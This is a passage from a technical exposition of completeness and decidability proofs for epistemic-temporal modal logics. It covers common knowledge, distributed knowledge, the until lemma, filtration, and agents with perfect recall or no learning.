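A list made from k formulas and their negations has at most 2^k atoms, so every consistent formula is true in some finite model whose size we can bound in advance. In principle, a computer can therefore check all models up to that size to decide whether S5 proves a formula. Better methods exist, but the problem is still hard. According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, deciding satisfiability in S5 is NP-complete for one agent, as it is in propositional logic. It is PSPACE-complete for two or more agents, and EXPTIME-complete if the language also has common knowledge.

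### Common knowledge breaks the construction

Adding C to the language makes the infinite model fail. Consider the set

{Ep, E²p, E³p, …, ¬Cp}.

The set containing ¬Cp and every E^k p with k ≥ 1 is not satisfiable, since Cp is true whenever every E^k p is. But each of its finite subsets is satisfiable. Let N be the largest k for which E^k p is in the subset, and take a row of N + 2 states. Agent 1 cannot tell the first state from the second, agent 2 cannot tell the second from the third, and so on, alternating along the row. Let p be false only at the last state. Then at the first state, E^k p is true for every k up to N, and Cp is false.

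As mentioned earlier, compactness fails for the set {¬Cp} ∪ {E^k p : k ≥ 1}, since every finite subset is satisfiable but the whole set is not. The axioms are sound, so every finite subset is consistent, and by definition the whole set is consistent. Lindenbaum's lemma extends it to a maximal consistent set Γ. Because Γ contains every E^k p, every set reachable from Γ in the canonical model contains p. Cp is therefore true at Γ although Γ contains ¬Cp, so the truth lemma fails.

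No sound system with finite proofs is strongly complete for a language with common knowledge, whatever axioms it has. Cp follows from all the formulas E^k p together but not from any finite number of them, and a proof can use only finitely many. In *Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge* (2024), for example, the four axiom systems without common knowledge are strongly complete, and the four with it are only weakly complete.

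To prove weak completeness, we build a finite model for each consistent formula φ. Replace each E in φ by a conjunction of K_i's. The list contains all subformulas of φ, the formula K_i Cψ for each agent i and each Cψ among them, and the negations of all these. The states are the atoms, and two atoms are indistinguishable to i when they contain the same K_i-formulas. The truth lemma needs one new step: *Cψ is in Γ exactly when ψ is in every atom reachable from Γ.*

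Suppose Cψ is in Γ. By C2, K_i Cψ is in Γ for every agent i, so K_i Cψ is also in every atom that i cannot distinguish from Γ. These atoms then contain Cψ and ψ, and we can repeat the argument along any chain.

Conversely, suppose ψ is in every reachable atom. Let χ be the disjunction, over all reachable atoms, of the conjunction of each atom's formulas. The system proves χ ⇒ ψ and, for every i, χ ⇒ K_i χ. If it did not prove the second, some reachable atom Δ would be consistent with i considering an unreachable atom Θ possible. But then K4 and K5 imply that Δ and Θ contain the same K_i-formulas, so Θ is reachable, a contradiction. The two implications give χ ⇒ E(ψ ∧ χ), and RC1 yields χ ⇒ Cψ. Since the formulas in Γ imply χ, Cψ is in Γ.

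The proof requires a finite list, because a disjunction of infinitely many conjunctions is not a formula. The same technique works for other base logics. *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (2026) uses it for intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every formula is either true or false.

### Pooled knowledge and the tree

A group G has **distributed knowledge** of φ, written D_G φ, if its members would know φ after pooling their information. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol. Together they have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan. Formally, D_G φ is true at s when φ is true at every state that no member of G can distinguish from s. In an interpreted system, these are the points where every member of G has the same local state as at the current point.

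The axioms for distributed knowledge D_G are those of S5, with D_G in place of K_i, together with D_{i} φ ⇔ K_i φ, and D_G φ ⇒ D_H φ whenever G is a subset of H. These axioms are complete, but the canonical model is not enough to prove this, even though adding D preserves compactness.

Suppose agent 1 sees one bit and agent 2 sees another. The only basic fact, p, is true when the bits are equal. The four states are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). At (0,0) neither agent knows p, but D_{1,2} p is true because no other state agrees with (0,0) on both bits.

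Flipping both bits changes neither the truth value of p nor what each agent can distinguish. So (0,0) and (1,1) make the same formulas true, and we call the set of these formulas Γ. Likewise, (0,1) and (1,0) make the same formulas true, and we call this set Δ. Agent 1 cannot tell (0,0) from (0,1), so Γ ∼1 Δ. Agent 2 cannot tell (0,0) from (1,0), so Γ ∼2 Δ. Neither agent can therefore distinguish Γ from Δ in the canonical model. Since Δ contains ¬p, D_{1,2} p is false at Γ, even though Γ contains D_{1,2} p.

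*Shhh! The Logic of Clandestine Operations* (2023) states the general problem that two sets can contain the same K_a-formulas and K_b-formulas, and so be indistinguishable to both a and b, but differ in formulas about what a and b know together. If Γ ∼G Δ means that Γ and Δ contain the same D_G-formulas, then ∼G is contained in the intersection of the relations ∼i for i in G, but need not equal it.

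The usual remedy is to unravel the canonical model into a tree, so that a set can occur as many separate states. The older proofs did this in stages and then folded the tree back into a model with equivalence relations. Wáng and Ågotnes (2020), in *Simpler completeness proofs for modal logics with intersection*, build the tree directly. Its states are paths

(Φ₀, G₁, Φ₁, …, G_n, Φ_n),

where each Φ_k is a maximal consistent set, each G_k is a group, and Φ_(k−1) ∼G_k Φ_k. The last set of a path determines which basic facts are true there. Each path is joined to the path without its last step, and the group G_n labels this link. Agent i cannot distinguish two paths when every label on the route between them in the tree contains i.

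Only one route between any two paths does not double back. If no member of G can distinguish the two paths, every label on that route contains all of G, so the last sets of the two paths contain the same D_G-formulas. So if D_G ψ is in one of these sets, ψ is in the other. If D_G ψ is not in the last set of a path, a version of the existence lemma gives a set Φ without ψ, and we extend the path by (G, Φ). No member of G can distinguish the old path from the new one. This proves the truth lemma, and strong completeness follows as before.

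In the example, agent 1 confuses (Γ) with (Γ, {1}, Δ), and agent 2 confuses it with (Γ, {2}, Δ). These states are different and correspond to (0,1) and (1,0). There is no path (Γ, {1,2}, Δ), because Γ contains D_{1,2} p and Δ does not. So there is no state ending in Δ that both agents confuse with (Γ), and D_{1,2} p is true at (Γ), as required.

The example also shows that "pooling" does not mean that the agents tell each other what they know. Agent 1 knows the same formulas whichever bit it sees, because no formula in the language mentions the bit, so hearing every formula agent 1 knows would not help agent 2. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues raise this difficulty and report that some researchers admit only models without such duplicate states. For interpreted systems I find the original definition natural, because the agents pool their local states, which include the bits.

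In some systems the local states of all agents together determine the global state, as they do with the two bits. Lomuscio and colleagues show that no formula built from the K_i alone characterizes this property, but φ ⇔ D_A φ does, where A is the group of all agents.

If the language has both D and C, Wáng and Ågotnes build the paths from the atoms of a finite list, which gives weak completeness, though the tree is still infinite. Its indistinguishability relations are equivalence relations, so constant runs turn it into an interpreted system in which formulas with D_G also keep their truth values.

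## Completeness for knowledge and time together

Constant runs were enough to turn the canonical model for knowledge into an interpreted system. In a language with ○ and U, the state has to change along a run, and the formulas in a maximal consistent set determine how. Let Γ be a maximal consistent set for S5^U_m, and let Γ′ be the set of all φ for which ○φ is in Γ. For every φ, Γ contains exactly one of ○φ and ¬○φ. By T2, ¬○φ is equivalent to ○¬φ, so Γ′ contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ. By T1, T2 and RT1, Γ′ is also consistent. Γ′ is therefore maximal consistent, and it is the only set that can come one step after Γ. Repeating the step gives a run Γ, Γ′, Γ″, ….

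On some of these runs the truth lemma fails. Let q be a basic fact, and consider the set

{◇q, ¬q, ○¬q, ○○¬q, …}.

The set {◇q, ¬q, ○¬q, ○○¬q, …} is consistent because every finite subset is true at the start of a run in which q becomes true late enough. By Lindenbaum's lemma, some maximal consistent set Γ contains it. Every set on the run from Γ contains ¬q, so ◇q is false at Γ even though ◇q is in Γ. As with common knowledge, this happens because proofs are finite. The formulas ¬q, ○¬q, ○○¬q, … together imply ¬◇q, but no finite number of them does.

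Discarding all sets that contain ◇q but exclude q at every moment does not help, because the truth lemma may require them for other sets. Suppose Γ contains ¬K_1 p together with K_1(¬p ⇒ ◇q), K_1(¬p ⇒ ¬q), K_1(¬p ⇒ ○¬q), and so on. Such a Γ exists because every finite part of this list is satisfiable. The truth lemma requires a set that contains ¬p and that agent 1 considers possible at Γ. Any such set contains ◇q and excludes q at every moment. If we discard all of them, K_1 p becomes true at Γ, even though Γ contains ¬K_1 p.

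Halpern and colleagues instead build a separate model for each consistent formula, using only finitely many formulas.

### Atoms and next steps

Let ψ be a consistent formula. Its **closure** is the smallest set of formulas that contains ψ and satisfies these conditions:

- it contains every subformula of its members;
- it contains ¬φ for every member φ that is not already a negation;
- it contains ECφ if it contains Cφ, and K_1 φ, …, K_m φ if it contains Eφ.

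The closure is finite, and its maximal consistent subsets are called atoms. For an atom s, let φ_s be the conjunction of its formulas. The system proves the disjunction of all the φ_s. To see this, take the conjunction of the tautologies χ ∨ ¬χ for all χ in the closure, distribute it into a disjunction with one disjunct for each way of choosing χ or ¬χ, and drop the disjuncts that the system refutes. The proof for agents that remember requires larger closures.

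Two atoms are related by ≈i when they contain the same K_i-formulas. We keep the symbol ∼i for points.

Take the formula ¬K_1 p ∧ ◇K_1 p, "agent 1 does not know p but eventually will". Whether p, K_1 p and ◇K_1 p are each included or negated determines the rest of the closure, which gives eight combinations. K3 excludes the two that contain K_1 p and ¬p. T3 excludes the one that contains p, K_1 p and ¬◇K_1 p. The other five are atoms.

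| Atom | p | K_1 p | ◇K_1 p | Atoms that can come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | true | true | true | a, b, c, d, e |
| b | true | false | true | a, b, c |
| c | false | false | true | a, b, c |
| d | true | false | false | d, e |
| e | false | false | false | d, e |

The formula we want to satisfy belongs to b and c. Atoms b, c, d and e contain no K_1-formulas, so ≈1 relates these four to one another, and a only to itself.

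The last column shows the **next-step relation**, where s → t when φ_s ∧ ○φ_t is consistent, that is, when the axioms do not rule out that the formulas in t hold one step after those in s. By T3, ◇K_1 p is equivalent to K_1 p ∨ ○◇K_1 p. At b and c, agent 1 does not know p, so ◇K_1 p must also hold at the next step. At d and e, ◇K_1 p is false, so it is also false at the next step. At a, K_1 p already makes ◇K_1 p true, so any atom can follow. All fifteen arrows are consistent because S5^U_m lets an agent learn or forget anything from one moment to the next. Even a → d is allowed, where the agent knows p, then stops knowing it although it is still true, and never knows it again.

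Two facts about the relation hold for every closure.

*If ○χ is in the closure and s → t, then ○χ is in s exactly when χ is in t.* If ○χ were in s and ¬χ in t, then φ_s ∧ ○φ_t would imply ○χ ∧ ○¬χ, which T2 excludes. If ¬○χ were in s and χ in t, the same formula would imply the contradiction ¬○χ ∧ ○χ.

*For every atom s, the system proves that φ_s implies ○(φ_t₁ ∨ … ∨ φ_t_k), where t₁, …, t_k are all the atoms t with s → t.* By RT1, the system proves that one of the φ_t holds at the next step. If s → t fails, the system proves φ_s ⇒ ¬○φ_t, and hence φ_s ⇒ ○¬φ_t by T2, so we can delete t from the disjunction. At least one atom must remain, since φ_s is consistent and so cannot imply ○*false*. Every atom therefore has a successor.

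The second argument uses the implication from ¬○φ to ○¬φ, the half of T2 that rules out branching time. The preprint by Halpern and colleagues gives only the converse, which must be a mistake.

### The until lemma

Atoms repair the construction because an atom may have several successors. If an atom contains ◇q, some sequence of steps from it leads to q. A maximal consistent set that contains ◇q has only one run, and that run may never reach q.

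**Until lemma.** Suppose α U β is in the closure. Then α U β is in an atom s exactly when there is a sequence s = s₀ → s₁ → … → s_n, with n ≥ 0, such that β is in s_n and α is in every earlier atom.

*Proof.* Suppose there is such a sequence. Since β is in s_n, so is α U β, by T3. If α U β is in s_(k+1), then φ_(s_k) ∧ ○φ_(s_(k+1)) implies α ∧ ○(α U β), which by T3 implies α U β. Since the conjunction is consistent, s_k cannot contain ¬(α U β), so it contains α U β. Repeating this step n times shows that s contains α U β.

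For the other direction, suppose α U β is in s but there is no such sequence. Then β is not in s, so by T3 α is. Let T be the set containing s and every atom reachable from s by steps that lead only to atoms containing α. No atom in T contains β, because otherwise the steps leading to it would form the required sequence. Take any step t → u from an atom t in T. Either u contains α and belongs to T, or u contains ¬α. In the second case u also contains ¬β, again because there is no such sequence.

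Let φ_T be the disjunction of the φ_t for t in T. The system proves

φ_T ⇒ ¬β and φ_T ⇒ ○(φ_T ∨ (¬α ∧ ¬β)).

Let χ be φ_T ∧ (α U β). Since χ excludes β, T3 shows that χ implies ○(α U β). By T3 again, α U β cannot hold where both α and β are false, so χ also implies ○φ_T. The system thus proves

χ ⇒ ¬β ∧ ○χ,

and RT2 gives χ ⇒ ¬(α U β). But α U β is part of χ, so the system refutes χ. This is impossible, because φ_s implies χ and is consistent.

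In the example, suppose neither b nor c had an arrow to a. The system would then prove that φ_b ∨ φ_c implies ¬K_1 p ∧ ○(φ_b ∨ φ_c). By RT2, φ_b would imply ¬◇K_1 p, so b would be inconsistent, because it contains ◇K_1 p.

Zenger (2026), in *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic*, remarks that proof systems for operators of this kind need a formal counterpart to induction. In S5^U_m, RT2 is that counterpart. We can apply it here only because the closure is finite. If T contained infinitely many sets, the disjunction φ_T would not be a formula.

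### Acceptable sequences

The until lemma guarantees that a suitable sequence exists, but a run might follow a different one. In the example b → b, so

b → b → b → b → …

is a sequence of permitted steps. Every atom in it contains ◇K_1 p, and none contains K_1 p. Each step is consistent with the axioms, and only the sequence as a whole is wrong.

An infinite sequence s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → … is **acceptable** if, whenever α U β is in s_n, there is some m ≥ n such that β is in s_m and α is in s_k for all k with n ≤ k < m. In the example, a sequence is unacceptable exactly when it contains only b and c from some point on. The sequences b, a, a, a, … and b, b, b, a, d, d, d, … are both acceptable.

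**Extension lemma.** Every finite sequence s₀ → … → s_n is the beginning of an acceptable one.

*Proof.* Let α U β be a formula in the first atom, s₀. If the sequence already contains an atom with β, preceded only by atoms with α, nothing needs to be done. Otherwise every atom in the sequence contains α and α U β, because by T3 an atom that contains α U β but not β contains α and implies ○(α U β), so the next atom contains α U β. Since s_n contains α U β, by the until lemma we can continue from s_n through atoms with α until we reach an atom with β.

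We do this for each of the finitely many until formulas in s₀, then for those in s₁, and so on. Whenever there is nothing to add, we append any successor of the last atom, so that the sequence keeps growing. Until formulas that we have already fulfilled stay fulfilled, because later additions only lengthen the sequence at its end. In the limit we get an infinite acceptable sequence.

For a formula without knowledge operators, the proof is now essentially finished, since a single acceptable sequence starting from an atom that contains the formula is a run in which the formula is true. If the formula contains K_i, we also need other runs. An agent that does not know p must consider possible some point where p is false, and that point must lie on a run in which every until formula is fulfilled.

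### Enriched systems

Before constructing such a set of runs, Halpern and colleagues state the conditions it must satisfy. This lets them use the same truth lemma in all their completeness proofs, for agents with or without memory.

An **enriched system** for ψ is a pair (ℛ, Σ), where ℛ is a set of runs and Σ assigns atoms to some of the points. It must satisfy four conditions:

1. If Σ(r, n) is defined, then Σ is defined at all later points of r, and the sequence Σ(r, n), Σ(r, n+1), … is acceptable.
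2. If Σ(r, n) is defined and (r, n) ∼i (r′, n′), then Σ(r′, n′) is defined and Σ(r, n) ≈i Σ(r′, n′).
3. If Σ(r, n) ≈i s, then there is a point (r′, n′) with (r, n) ∼i (r′, n′) and Σ(r′, n′) = s.
4. If Σ(r, n) contains ¬Cφ, then Σ(r′, n′) contains ¬φ for some point (r′, n′) reachable from (r, n).

Condition 2 ensures that an agent considers possible only what its K_i-formulas allow, and condition 3 ensures that it considers possible everything they allow. We get an interpreted system by making a basic fact p true at (r, n) exactly when Σ(r, n) is defined and contains p.

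The existence lemma for atoms holds as it did without time. If ¬K_i χ is in an atom s, then some atom t with s ≈i t contains ¬χ.

**Truth lemma for enriched systems.** If φ is in the closure and Σ(r, n) is defined, then φ is true at (r, n) exactly when Σ(r, n) contains φ.

The proof is by induction on the length of φ. For basic facts the claim holds by definition, and for ¬ and ∧ it follows from the maximality of atoms.

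*Next.* ○χ is true at (r, n) exactly when χ is true at (r, n+1). By the induction hypothesis, this holds exactly when χ is in Σ(r, n+1). Since Σ(r, n) → Σ(r, n+1), χ is in Σ(r, n+1) exactly when ○χ is in Σ(r, n).

*Until.* Suppose α U β is in Σ(r, n). The atoms along r form an acceptable sequence, so β is in Σ(r, n′) for some n′ ≥ n, and α is in every atom along r from time n to n′ − 1. By the induction hypothesis, β is true at (r, n′) and α is true at every point of r from time n to n′ − 1, so α U β is true at (r, n). Conversely, suppose α U β is true at (r, n). By the induction hypothesis, the atoms along r from n to n′ form a sequence of the kind described in the until lemma, so α U β is in Σ(r, n). Halpern and colleagues cite their version of the until lemma for both directions, but the first direction needs acceptability, because the lemma provides some sequence and not necessarily the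 one that r follows.

For the knowledge case, suppose K_i χ is in Σ(r, n), and let (r′, n′) be any point that i cannot distinguish from (r, n). By condition 2, K_i χ is also in Σ(r′, n′), and so χ is too, by K3. By the induction hypothesis, χ is true at (r′, n′). Since (r′, n′) was arbitrary, K_i χ is true at (r, n). Conversely, suppose K_i χ is not in Σ(r, n). By the existence lemma, there is an atom t ≈i Σ(r, n) that contains ¬χ. By condition 3, some point that i cannot distinguish from (r, n) has t as its atom. χ is false at that point, so K_i χ is false at (r, n).

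*Everyone knows.* By C1, Eχ is in an atom exactly when every K_i χ is, so this case reduces to the previous one.

*Common knowledge.* Suppose Cχ is in Σ(r, n). By condition 2, consecutive atoms along any chain of indistinguishable points are related by the ≈i, so every atom along the chain contains Cχ and χ, as in the finite model without time. Hence χ is true at every reachable point, and Cχ is true at (r, n). If ¬Cχ is in Σ(r, n), condition 4 gives a reachable point where χ is false, so Cχ is false at (r, n).

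### Building the runs

We still have to construct an enriched system. If agents need not know the time, we can take one run for each acceptable sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and let agent i's local state at time n be the set of K_i-formulas in s_n. By the extension lemma, every atom s begins such a run, so whenever condition 3 requires a point with atom s, we can use the first point of that run.

With clocks, the first point of a run is no longer enough. An agent at time 7 considers only points at time 7 possible, so the system needs a run that has s at time 7. Halpern and colleagues solve this by putting blank moments in front. For every N ≥ 0 and every acceptable sequence s_N, s_(N+1), …, their system has a run r that is blank until time N and then goes through the sequence:

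- from time N on, agent i's local state at time n consists of n and the list of K_i-formulas in s_n, the environment's state is s_n, and Σ(r, n) = s_n;
- before time N, agent i's local state consists of n and the whole sequence, including the blanks, the environment's state is blank, and Σ is undefined.

Including the whole future of the run in an agent's state is odd but harmless, since the truth lemma does not cover blank moments. A blank symbol would work equally well. The blanks serve only to delay the start of the sequence, so that we do not have to find N atoms that could lead up to s_N.

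Condition 1 holds because the sequences are acceptable. For condition 2, suppose (r, n) ∼i (r′, n′) and Σ(r, n) is defined. The two local states agree, so n = n′, and i has the same list of K_i-formulas at both points. Hence Σ(r′, n′) is also defined, and Σ(r, n) ≈i Σ(r′, n′). For condition 3, suppose Σ(r, n) ≈i s. By the extension lemma, some acceptable sequence starts with s. Putting n blank moments in front of it gives a run r′ with Σ(r′, n) = s, and agent i has the same local state at (r, n) and (r′, n). For condition 4, recall that if an atom contains ¬Cφ, some chain of atoms, each related to the next by some ≈i, leads from it to an atom with ¬φ. By condition 3, we can follow this chain from point to point in the system.

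Since ψ is consistent, some atom contains it. Let r be the run without blanks that corresponds to an acceptable sequence starting with this atom. By the truth lemma, ψ is true at (r, 0). Every consistent formula is therefore satisfiable in a synchronous system, which proves S5^U_m complete both for synchronous systems and for all systems. The same proof covers the language with common knowledge once we add C1, C2 and RC1 to the axiom system.

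In the example, let r be the run for b, a, a, a, …. At time 0, agent 1's local state is the clock reading 0 with an empty list. It has the same state at the start of the run for c, a, a, a, …, where p is false, so it does not know p. At time 1 its list contains K_1 p. The agent has this state only at points whose atom is a, where p is always true, so it knows p. Hence ¬K_1 p ∧ ◇K_1 p is true at (r, 0). The agent does not know at time 0 that it will learn p, because it cannot rule out the run e, e, e, …, in which it never learns p.

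The runs of this system start in many different global states. Halpern and colleagues obtain a unique initial state by applying the conversion described earlier, which adds a new first moment to every run. The clocks are now one tick behind, but they still determine the time. Since ψ is true at (r⁺, 1), S5^U_m is also complete for systems with a unique initial state, with or without clocks.

### Filtration

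Halpern and colleagues never construct the infinite canonical model. *Untangled* (2022), a paper on the logic of topological systems that change over time, describes two standard ways of proving completeness for linear temporal logic. One uses finite sets directly. The other starts from the canonical model and makes it finite by **filtration**, which merges states that agree on a finite list of formulas. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (2025) uses filtration for a logic of evidence, merging canonical states that agree on the closure of the formula in question.

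For S5^U_m, both constructions give the same atoms and the same next-step relation. Each atom is the intersection of some maximal consistent set with the closure, so merging the sets that agree on the closure leaves one state per atom. There is an arrow from one merged state to another if some set in the first has its successor in the second. If φ_s ∧ ○φ_t is consistent, some maximal consistent set Γ contains it, and the successor of Γ contains φ_t, so there is an arrow from s to t. Conversely, if there is an arrow from s to t, some Γ contains φ_s and its successor contains φ_t, so Γ contains φ_s ∧ ○φ_t, which is therefore consistent.

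Filtration repairs "eventually" by merging states. Some maximal consistent sets contain ◇K_1 p and ¬K_1 p, but their runs never reach K_1 p. In the merged model, they share a state with other sets whose runs do reach it. Merging also means that the next-step relation is no longer a function, so the proof has to choose paths and discard the unacceptable ones.

Merging can also destroy other properties that the models need. In *Untangled*, the canonical model has a continuity property that filtration does not preserve, so the paper proves completeness by a different method. In other cases, finer merging is enough to preserve the needed properties.

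*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) gives such a proof. "STIT" stands for "see to it that", and the logic describes what agents bring about and what they ought to do. Its axioms for ○ and U are those of S5^U_m. Its models are synchronous interpreted systems whose runs, which Rong and Ding call histories, can share a past and then separate. One operator expresses that a formula is settled, meaning true now in every history that has not yet separated from the present one.

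Rong and Ding start from the canonical model, where the truth lemma fails for "until" in the way described above. They choose a finite list of formulas that contains ○(α U β) along with each α U β, and then filter. But the merged model must also satisfy a condition on how histories separate. If two histories have not separated by time t + 1, every agent must have acted the same way in both at time t. To preserve this condition, Rong and Ding merge two maximal consistent sets only if they meet two requirements:

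- they contain the same formulas from the list;
- the alternatives that are still open at one set contain the same selections from the list as the alternatives open at the other.

So if one of two merged sets has an open alternative, the other has an alternative in the same merged state. This could fail if the sets agreed only on the list.

The merged relation that describes an agent's choices need not be transitive, so Rong and Ding replace it with its transitive closure. The analogue of K4 ensures that this does not change which formulas on the list are true. They prove their until lemma as above, using the same induction rule, except that the formula describing a merged state has to mention the state's open alternatives as well as its own formulas.

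The last stage turns each acceptable path through the merged model into a history. Histories that have not separated must have matching pasts, so blank moments would not work here. Suppose the proof needs a history h′ that has the state s at time t and has not separated from a given history h. Rong and Ding extend s backwards. At each earlier time, the condition on separation guarantees a state that leads to the one already chosen and in which all agents act as they do in h. They then extend the finite path forwards to an acceptable one. Finally, they duplicate histories, because the relation for the joint action of all agents may be smaller than the intersection of the individual relations. The same difficulty arises with distributed knowledge.

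Both constructions bound the size of the models in advance, so they yield decision procedures, as the finite models for S5 did. According to Halpern and colleagues, the validity problem for S5^U_m is in PSPACE, and in EXPTIME if the language has common knowledge and there are at least two agents. For two or more agents, these are the same classes as for knowledge alone. The finer merging of Rong and Ding records sets of selections, so the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Searching through these models puts satisfiability in 2-EXPSPACE. Rong and Ding call this a very rough upper bound and believe that existing automata-based methods would show the problem to be 2-EXPTIME-complete.

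## Agents that remember, and systems no axioms can capture

The synchronous construction uses blank moments to put an atom at the right time. This does not work for agents with perfect recall, because they would notice the blank moments. The local state of such an agent has to contain the whole history of its lists of K_i-formulas, and any atom the agent considers possible needs a past in which the agent had the same lists.

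S5^U_m allows steps for which no such past exists. The formula K_1 ○p ∧ ○¬K_1 p says that agent 1 knows p will be true next, but at the next step does not know p. Let s be an atom that contains this formula, and suppose s → t. Since t contains ¬K_1 p, some atom t′ ≈1 t contains ¬p. If the agent has perfect recall, it considers t′ possible at t only if t′ can follow an atom where the agent's list was the same as at s. Any such atom contains K_1 ○p, and therefore ○p, so only atoms that contain p can follow it, and t′ does not.

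### A past for every possible atom

KT2 refutes the formula in this example. In general, it removes every step that leaves an atom without a suitable past.

**Past lemma.** Suppose the axioms include KT2. If s → t and t ≈i t′, then there is an atom s′ such that s ≈i s′ and s′ → t′.

The proof uses two facts about atoms. Let Φ_s be the disjunction of the formulas φ_v for all atoms v ≈i s.

- φ_s implies K_i Φ_s, so the agent knows that it is at one of the atoms with its present list.
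- If t ≈i t′, then φ_t implies L_i φ_t′, so the agent considers every such atom possible.

*Proof.* Suppose there is no such s′. Then for every s′ ≈i s, φ_s′ implies ¬○φ_t′, which by T2 is equivalent to ○¬φ_t′. So Φ_s implies ○¬φ_t′, and φ_s implies K_i ○¬φ_t′. By KT2, φ_s implies ○K_i ¬φ_t′. Since s → t, the formula φ_t ∧ K_i ¬φ_t′ is consistent. But φ_t implies L_i φ_t′, a contradiction.

The system now has one run for each acceptable sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and agent i's local state at time n is the sequence of its lists at s₀, …, s_n. The length of this sequence gives the time. Suppose t ≈i s_n, so that agent i has to consider t possible at time n. Applying the lemma n times, working backwards from t, gives atoms t₀ → … → t_n = t with t_j ≈i s_j for every j. By the extension lemma, this sequence extends to an acceptable one. The corresponding run has t at time n, and agent i has the same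 local state there as in the original run.

### Why nested knowledge needs larger closures

The fact that φ_t implies L_i φ_t′ can fail for the atoms used so far. Take the formula

K_1 ○(p ∨ q) ∧ ○(¬K_1 p ∧ ¬K_1 q).

The agent knows that p or q will be true next, and at the next moment it knows neither p nor q. This is consistent with KT2. But K_1(p ∨ q) is not in the closure, so an atom at the second moment does not contain it. That atom is related by ≈1 to another in which p and q are both false, and no atom with the agent's earlier list can lead to this other atom.

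Halpern and colleagues repair this by adding formulas about the agent's knowledge of disjunctions. If t′ is an atom, ¬φ_t′ is equivalent to a disjunction of formulas in the closure. Once K_1 of this disjunction is added, every atom determines whether agent 1 has ruled out t′. The new formulas make the atoms more detailed, but this is no problem for agent 1, who knows which K_1-formulas are true.

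Adding K_1-formulas to the atoms does cause trouble for agent 2. To settle which of the more detailed atoms agent 2 considers possible, we need K_2-formulas about disjunctions of the new K_1-formulas. These in turn require further K_1-formulas, and so on without end. The process can stop only because ψ, the formula to be satisfied, has limited nesting. Its **alternation depth** d is the largest number of changes of agent along a nest of K-operators, counting the first operator as a change. For example, K_1 ¬K_2 K_1 p has depth 3, and K_1 □K_1 p has depth 1.

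The closures come in levels:

- cl_0 is the closure used before;
- cl_(k,i) adds to cl_k the formulas K_i δ and ¬K_i δ for every disjunction δ of distinct formulas in cl_k;
- cl_(k+1) is the union of cl_(k,1), …, cl_(k,m).

These sets are the **k-closures**. A state is now a pair (σ, X), where σ is a sequence of at most d agents with no agent twice in a row, and X is an atom. The run meant to satisfy ψ uses the empty sequence and atoms of cl_d. If σ has length l and ends with agent i, X is an atom of cl_(d−l,i). σ does not change within a run.

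When agent i must consider something possible at a state with sequence σ, the system supplies a state with sequence σ#i, which is σ if σ already ends in i and σ with i added at the end otherwise. For example, considering what agent 1 thinks possible leads from the empty sequence to 1, and then considering what agent 2 thinks possible leads to 12. Each change of agent uses up one level of detail, and d levels are enough to evaluate ψ. States at different levels may be related by ≈i, provided that they have the same σ#i and contain the same K_i-formulas.

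An **enriched+ system** satisfies the first two conditions for an enriched system and a new version of the third:

- if Σ(r, n) has sequence σ, s has sequence σ#i, and Σ(r, n) ≈i s, then some point that i cannot distinguish from (r, n) has the state s.

The truth lemma now covers a formula φ from cl_0 at a state with sequence σ = i₁…i_k only if K_i₁ … K_i_k φ has alternation depth at most d. It therefore covers ψ at the empty sequence. The past lemma also holds, with s and t at level σ, and s′ and t′ at level σ#i. Since the conversion that adds a common first moment preserves clocks and perfect recall, S5^U_m with KT2 is complete for synchronous systems with perfect recall, with or without a unique initial state.

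A closure with N formulas has 2^N − 1 non-empty disjunctions, so each level of the construction adds an exponential to the size. The atoms of the largest closure add one more, so the number of states can be a tower of d + 1 exponentials. The method does not apply to common knowledge because common knowledge has no finite alternation depth.

### When the agent has no clock

Without clocks, an agent may stay in one local state for several ticks, so t′ need not come immediately after an atom that matches s. Suppose the axioms include KT3, and let s → t and t ≈i t′. Then either s ≈i t′, or there are states

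s′ → u₀ → u₁ → … → u_n = t′

with s ≈i s′ and u_l ≈i t for every l. The agent first has the list it has at s, then the list it has at t, and keeps the latter until t′.

This explains the complicated form of KT3. At s, the agent knows Φ_s. At t, it knows Φ_t and considers t′ possible. If we take φ₁ to be Φ_s, φ₂ to be Φ_t and φ₃ to be ¬φ_t′, the left side of KT3 holds. So at s the agent considers it possible that

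K_i Φ_s U (K_i Φ_t U φ_t′).

Some state related to s by ≈i is consistent with this formula. Applying the until lemma twice then gives a sequence of steps that stays among states with the first list, passes to states with the second list, and ends at t′.

KT1 guarantees much less. If no state related to s led to t′, the agent would know □¬φ_t′ at s, and by KT1 it could not consider t′ possible at t. So there is a path to t′ from some s′ related to s, but the agent may have other lists along the way. In the three-run counterexample to KT1, the only run in which p becomes true passes through state c, where the agent has a different list.

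We again build the runs from acceptable sequences, and agent i's local state is its sequence of lists with consecutive repetitions omitted. Condition 3 follows by induction on n. Suppose the agent must consider t′ possible at (r, n). If t′ is also related to the state at time n − 1, the induction hypothesis gives the required point. Otherwise it gives a run r′ that reaches s′ at some time n′, where the agent has the same local state as at (r, n − 1). We keep r′ up to n′, append u₀, …, u_n, and extend the result to an acceptable sequence. The agent's list changes once along the appended part, as it does between n − 1 and n in r.

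### Agents that do not learn

For no learning, the agent needs matching futures rather than matching pasts. With clocks, KT5 provides them one step at a time.

**Future lemma.** Suppose the axioms include KT5. If s ≈i t and s → s′, then there is a state t′ with t → t′ and s′ ≈i t′.

*Proof.* Since φ_s ∧ ○φ_s′ is consistent and φ_s′ implies K_i Φ_s′, the formula φ_s ∧ ○K_i Φ_s′ is consistent. By KT5, so is φ_s ∧ K_i ○Φ_s′. Because s ≈i t, φ_s implies L_i φ_t, so L_i φ_t ∧ K_i ○Φ_s′ is consistent. Then φ_t ∧ ○Φ_s′ is consistent, since otherwise ○Φ_s′ would imply ¬φ_t, and by R2 and K2, K_i ○Φ_s′ would imply K_i ¬φ_t. Since Φ_s′ is a disjunction, φ_t ∧ ○φ_t′ is consistent for some t′ ≈i s′.

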